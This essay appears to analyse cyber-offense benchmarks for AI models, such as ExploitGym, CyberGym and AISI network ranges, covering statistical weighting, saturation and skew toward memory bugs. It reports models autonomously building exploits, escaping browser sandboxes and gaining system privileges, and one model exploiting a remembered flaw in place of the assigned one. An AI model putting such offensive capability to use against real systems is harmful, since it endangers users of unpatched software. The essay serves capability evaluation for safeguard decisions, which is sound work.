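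Firefox, FreeBSD and Linux are also open source, so these examples are weaker evidence about Windows, iPhones or commercial firewalls. A company could make such evidence far more useful by listing every target its model attempted and the time and money spent on each. Shehada and Qian did something close to this for Android, where their agents exploited 17 (11%) of the initial 152 kernel flaws.

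## What a score says about overall offensive capability

An agent's overall success rate depends on how well it does against each kind of target and on how common each kind is:

$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the agent's success rate in stratum $k$, and $w_k$ is that stratum's share of the target population. A suite's headline score is the same sum, with the suite's own task shares as the weights. In ExploitGym, those shares are 58% userspace programs, 21% V8 and 21% Linux kernel. They reflect which bugs the designers could obtain and rebuild, not how often attackers attack each kind of software.

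### Different weights can change the ranking

On ExploitGym as a whole, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 17.5% to 13.4%. The order depends on the mix, because Mythos Preview did better on userspace programs and GPT-5.5 did better on kernels. Suppose that the target population contains only those two kinds of software:

| Kernel share of the population | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.6% | 13.7% |
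| 25% | 17.0% | 13.1% |
| 50% | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| 57% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| 75% | 9.8% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 6.2% | 11.4% |

GPT-5.5 leads when kernels make up more than about 57% of the mix. That figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 22 kernel successes for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Mythos Preview. If the two models' runs are independent, the 95% interval for the crossover starts at about 27% and has no upper end, since the data are consistent with Mythos Preview being at least as good on kernels.

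Mythos Preview's lead on the full suite is better supported. Of the 898 tasks both models attempted, Mythos Preview solved 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview did not. That is a lead of 4.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points. But the lead applies only to ExploitGym's mix of software.

### Weighting can't fill an empty stratum

Reweighting works when a suite has too few kernel tasks, but not when it has none. Let $c$ be the share of the population that a suite covers and $s$ the score on that part, with correct weights. The agent's success rate on the rest could be anything from 0 to 1, so

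$$cs \;\le\; p \;\le\; cs + (1 - c)$$

If a suite covers 40% of the population and an agent scores 90% on it, the agent's overall success rate lies between 36% and 96%. The range is 60 points wide whatever the agent scores, because the suite leaves 60% of the population untested. A perfect score would raise both ends by only four points. Covering more of the population would narrow the range.

CyberGym is a more extreme case if the target population is all published CVEs, because memory bugs make up at most about 16% of them. Even if CyberGym's open-source programs represented all software with memory bugs, a score of 85.6% would be compatible with an overall rate anywhere from 14% to 98%.

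Assumptions about the missing software can narrow the range. If it is no easier to attack than the software in the suite, the range in the first example becomes 36% to 90%. In ExploitGym, the three strongest models succeeded on kernels at 0.07 to 0.83 times their userspace rates. If the same ratios held for the missing 60%, the overall rate would be between 40% and 81%. This range is only illustrative, because the ratios come from one suite and one type of missing software, and it is still too wide to support a precise claim.

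### Tasks from the same project count for less

Even within the strata a suite covers, the number of tasks exaggerates how much information it contains, because results on tasks from the same project tend to be alike. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

$n$ is the number of tasks, $m$ is the number of tasks per project, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same project. CyberGym's 1,507 tasks come from 188 projects, an average of eight each. If the correlation is 0.2 and each project has the same number of tasks, they provide about as much information as 630 independent tasks.

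However, ten of the projects supply 37.6% of the tasks, which reduces the effective number of tasks to about 260 at most. With the same correlation, a project can count for at most five independent tasks, however many it supplies. The 92 Ghostscript tasks in CyberGym-E2E, for example, provide about as much information about software in general as five tasks from five different projects.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. The higher score would have a margin of error of 1.8 points if all the tasks were independent, and about 4.2 points with an effective sample of 260. A comparison on the same tasks is more precise than either score alone, but readers would need the results for each task to work out how much more. Without them, a lead of 1.8 points is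 weak evidence that one model is better at this kind of bug.

### CyberGym went from too hard to too easy in a year

When Wang, Shi and colleagues released CyberGym in June 2025, the best combination of model and agent software reproduced 11.9% of its flaws. By April 2026, the best reported score was 83.1%. The table combines the June 2025 result with figures from Machine Heart, depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

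| Model | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% |

Some of the rise comes from changes in test conditions. For example, Wang, Shi and colleagues switched off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended reasoning to save money. But no plausible change of this kind explains a sevenfold increase, so the models clearly became much better at this task.

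depthfirst, a security company, reports that several companies now claim more than 90%. Its researchers found that some of the remaining failures were faults in the test. In some cases, the description, the patch and the reference answer didn't match. In others, the agent triggered a different bug. They argue that a difference between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark. depthfirst has built its own internal alternative, so it isn't a neutral party, but faults of this kind are likely in any large automatically built suite.

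In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card (a report on a new model's tests) for Mythos Preview that CyberGym and work on real code were "more reflective of model capability" than puzzles from hacking contests. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 dropped CyberGym because the best models were scoring close to the maximum.

A saturated suite can make unequal models look equal. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the confusion over Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 to this. Several of the benchmarks people first used to compare them were nearly saturated, although the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Some testers had also used an earlier, weaker version of the model under the same name.

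Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 show the same effect within a single suite. In its internal OSS-Fuzz test, a model searches about 830 entry points to open-source programs for new flaws and tries to exploit any it finds. In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine.

| Test and result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: at least a memory-error crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
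| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 perform almost equally well at causing crashes or making partial progress, but Mythos 5 produced three times as many complete exploits as Opus 5 in the OSS-Fuzz test and 1.7 times as many in Firefox. A suite like CyberGym, which requires only a crash, would show almost none of that difference.

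### The newer suites have a different skew

OpenAI went through a similar change. It reported 90% on CVE-Bench (UIUC) for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and had retired the suite as saturated by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four public benchmarks in its place:

- ExploitBench, with 41 V8 bugs
- ExploitGym, which now has 869 tasks
- SEC-bench Pro, with 183 flaws in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, which the model has to find
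- SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how compiled programs behave without their source code

OpenAI added an internal set of 20 recent V8 bugs and Sandbox Bench, an internal suite of 22 challenges.

These tests are harder than CVE-Bench, but replacing CVE-Bench with them also removed web applications from OpenAI's automated tests of known flaws. The four suites of known flaws contain 1,113 tasks in total, counting any overlapping tasks more than once. Of these, 425 (38%) concern JavaScript engines, and none concerns a web application like Tutor LMS. No suite is dedicated to cross-site scripting or SQL injection, which together make up more than a quarter of published CVEs.

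Anthropic similarly chose OSS-Fuzz, Firefox, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which all test mainly memory bugs in C and C++ programs. It used the same four for its later Mythos 5.1. Its other new test, CyScenarioBench, simulates attacks on whole networks.

Both companies list how many ExploitGym tasks come from each type of software, and OpenAI notes that ExploitBench does not test a complete browser. But each company gives one overall result, and neither compares this mix of tasks with the vulnerabilities that exist or that attackers exploit. Wang, Schiller and colleagues list the absence of Windows, iOS and Android as a limitation of ExploitGym, and neither company repeats this limitation when it reports its score.

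### OpenAI's Critical threshold covers more than the suites test

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The framework's highest cyber level is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

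"Many" refers to a population of systems, but the definition doesn't give a number or say which systems count as critical. Benchmarks built from known flaws also can't show whether an agent meets the definition. ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the agent the flaw to exploit, while SEC-bench Pro makes it find flaws but asks only for a proof of concept, not a working exploit.

Astra's 100% on ExploitBench is weak evidence of overall offensive capability, because the model may have remembered older flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different known V8 flaw and succeeded with that. It scored 39.0% on 20 newer bugs, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* The two scores may not be directly comparable, because ExploitBench gives full credit for a bug if any of five attempts takes control, while OpenAI describes the newer results as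 rates of code execution. With only 20 bugs, the margin of error on the 39.0% could be as much as 21 points.

The case for the Critical rating therefore depends heavily on tests that OpenAI's experts supervised without guiding the research. Astra searched real products for unknown flaws, using their source code and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it escaped a browser's restrictions and ran code on the computer. The experts found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the normal defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it gained the highest privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

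The security company Irregular tested Astra on a wider range of products. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

That doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's findings, since Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "hardened" or given the model less time, but it does make "many hardened systems" harder to establish. OpenAI has good evidence for a browser and an operating system whose source code the model could read. Extending this to many critical systems requires a judgement about kinds of system it has not reported testing. Treating the model as Critical is still reasonable, because waiting for evidence from every kind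 of system would mean releasing it with weaker safeguards in the meantime.

### Network ranges test a whole attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must move from machine to machine until it reaches a goal, such as stealing data. The ranges contain weaknesses that are common in real organisations, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A suite of CVEs can cover only some of these, because configuration errors and reused passwords usually have no CVE number.

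Anthropic published the institute's results for an early version of Opus 5 on three ranges:

| Range | What it simulates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A company network | Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life | A similar network with basic defences, such as anti-virus software | Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Opus 5 did not complete it, but Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts |

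The institute judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security, once they had access. Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 5 at developing exploits, so scores on exploitation suites would have led to a different prediction. One likely explanation is that an agent with a reused password doesn't need a new exploit. Skill at exploiting memory bugs may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model can attack poorly maintained networks, which many organisations have.

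The ranges are also unrepresentative, because they are small, the agent starts inside the network, and nobody responds when the monitoring software detects it. With only ten attempts, a score of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. The results are useful evidence about a different part of an attack, but they don't show how well an agent could attack the phones and firewalls that the CVE benchmarks leave out.

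### What a reader can conclude from a score

A high score shows that the agent can do the task for the languages, bug classes and software types the suite covers, under the suite's conditions, if the success check is sound and the model didn't remember the answers. That matters because an agent that can exploit flaws in FFmpeg or V8 can threaten anyone who runs unpatched versions.

A low score doesn't set an upper limit on a model's ability elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 solved one of ExploitGym's 193 kernel tasks but completed 23 of 25 Linux tasks in KEX-bench. Agents may also fail because they refuse, run out of time or use unsuitable software. For similar reasons, OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do. A saturated score doesn't set an upper limit either, even for the same kind of software, because the suite has no harder tasks left on which a model could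 do better than others.

Changes over time are more reliable than levels. If models A and B take the same suite and $v_k$ is the suite's share of tasks in stratum $k$, the difference between their scores is

$$\Delta = \sum_k v_k \left(p_k^B - p_k^A\right)$$

If model B beats model A by the same number of points in every stratum, that difference is correct for any target population, even if both scores are far too high or too low. Impossible tasks and lenient checks also affect both models, so their effects partly cancel out. Anthropic found that Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, up from two for Opus 4.8. This is strong evidence of progress on V8, whatever the models' success rates on browsers in general.

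Scores are comparable only if the suite and test conditions stay the same, and they often don't. ExploitGym shrank from 898 tasks to 869, and its updated version keeps the test environment offline. OpenAI also replaced the two-hour limit with a limit on the amount of text the model can produce. Astra's 42.4%, which noze also reports, is therefore not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's earlier 13.4%. Newer models may also have seen more of the answers in training. Wang, Shi and colleagues found no strong sign of this in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on flaws published before and after its training data ended. OpenAI's experience with ExploitBench suggests the problem has since become more serious.

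### Whether the skew makes models look too dangerous

Benchmark scores may overstate a model's overall offensive capability. The suites favour open-source software, for which the agent usually gets the source code, a description of the flaw and sometimes a PoC. Some of the web applications are obscure and badly written. ExploitGym's headline results come from tests with standard defences switched off. Attackers trying to get into a company may face commercial products, current defences and people watching the network, so a model's success rate would probably be lower there.

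But much of this concerns the test conditions rather than the mix of software. A suite of commercial firewalls could also supply source code and switch off defences. The missing software may not always be harder to attack. Command injection, for example, doesn't require the attacker to control a program's memory. These suites contain very little of it, though it is much more common among exploited flaws than among published ones.

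Other features of the suites make models look less dangerous than they are. ExploitGym gives credit only for exploiting the assigned flaw, but an attacker could use any flaw that works. Counting every successful attack raises Mythos Preview's total from 157 tasks to 226 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 210, which cuts the gap between them from 4.1 percentage points to 1.8. Each model also had only one attempt per task. Together, the models exploited the assigned flaw in 239 tasks, though that total includes some runs that were given six hours instead of two.

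An average score is also a poor guide to what attackers can do when they choose their targets. Mythos Preview exploited only 6.2% of ExploitGym's kernel flaws, but an attacker who could try it on 20 flaws drawn at random from the same pool would have about a 72% chance of at least one success. An attacker willing to break into any poorly defended company can look for targets in the category where the agent does best, so its failures in other categories don't protect the victims.

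The skew can therefore make a score overstate or understate a model's capability, depending on the question. Current suites probably overstate the share of all vulnerabilities a model could exploit, mainly because they supply so much help. But a model with a low average score could still do serious damage somewhere. Decisions about safeguards depend more on that risk, so it would be a mistake to discount a high score because the suite is narrow, or to be reassured by a low one.

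### Better reports and better samples

The easiest improvement is to report results separately for each category of task, with the number of tasks and a margin of error for each. Wang, Schiller and colleagues do this by type of software, and any company that runs ExploitGym could do the same without further testing. Readers could then weight the results to match the software they use. OpenAI already breaks down its results for Sandbox Bench. Astra succeeded against 45.5% of the targets overall, but its success varied by type: four of five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of 14 file readers and one of three network filters.

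Reporting can't fill empty strata, so designers would also need quotas, meaning a minimum number of tasks for each kind of software. With 100 independent tasks in a stratum, the margin of error is at most about ten points, and an agent that fails all of them probably has a true success rate below 3%. A suite of CyberGym's size could cover 15 strata at that level. The tasks should come from as many projects as possible, because a fiftieth Ghostscript bug adds almost no information. Kernel and firmware tasks take much more work than those from OSS-Fuzz, so quotas might have to start at 30 tasks per stratum, which would give margins of up to 18 points but still be far better than leaving out a kind of software, such as firewalls, entirely.

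Private targets reduce the risk of memorised answers and let designers include software they can't redistribute. SRE-Bench uses 19 unpublished programs, including firmware, in several languages. But its 262 tasks average nearly 14 per program, so under the correlation assumed earlier they carry about as much information as 74 independent tasks. Astra solved 99.2% of the 262 tasks in at least one of four attempts, so this suite is also close to saturation. It tests understanding of compiled programs and doesn't measure exploitation.

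Private tests also require readers to trust the tester. OpenAI withholds the names of the browser and the operating system that Astra attacked because users may still be running unpatched versions. That is a good reason to delay naming them, but testers can usually report immediately how many targets of each type they tried, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. For Irregular's 226 challenges, OpenAI gives the total solved and mentions browsers, phones and databases among the successes. Readers would learn much more about the danger to phones from the number of phones Irregular tested than from another point on the overall score.
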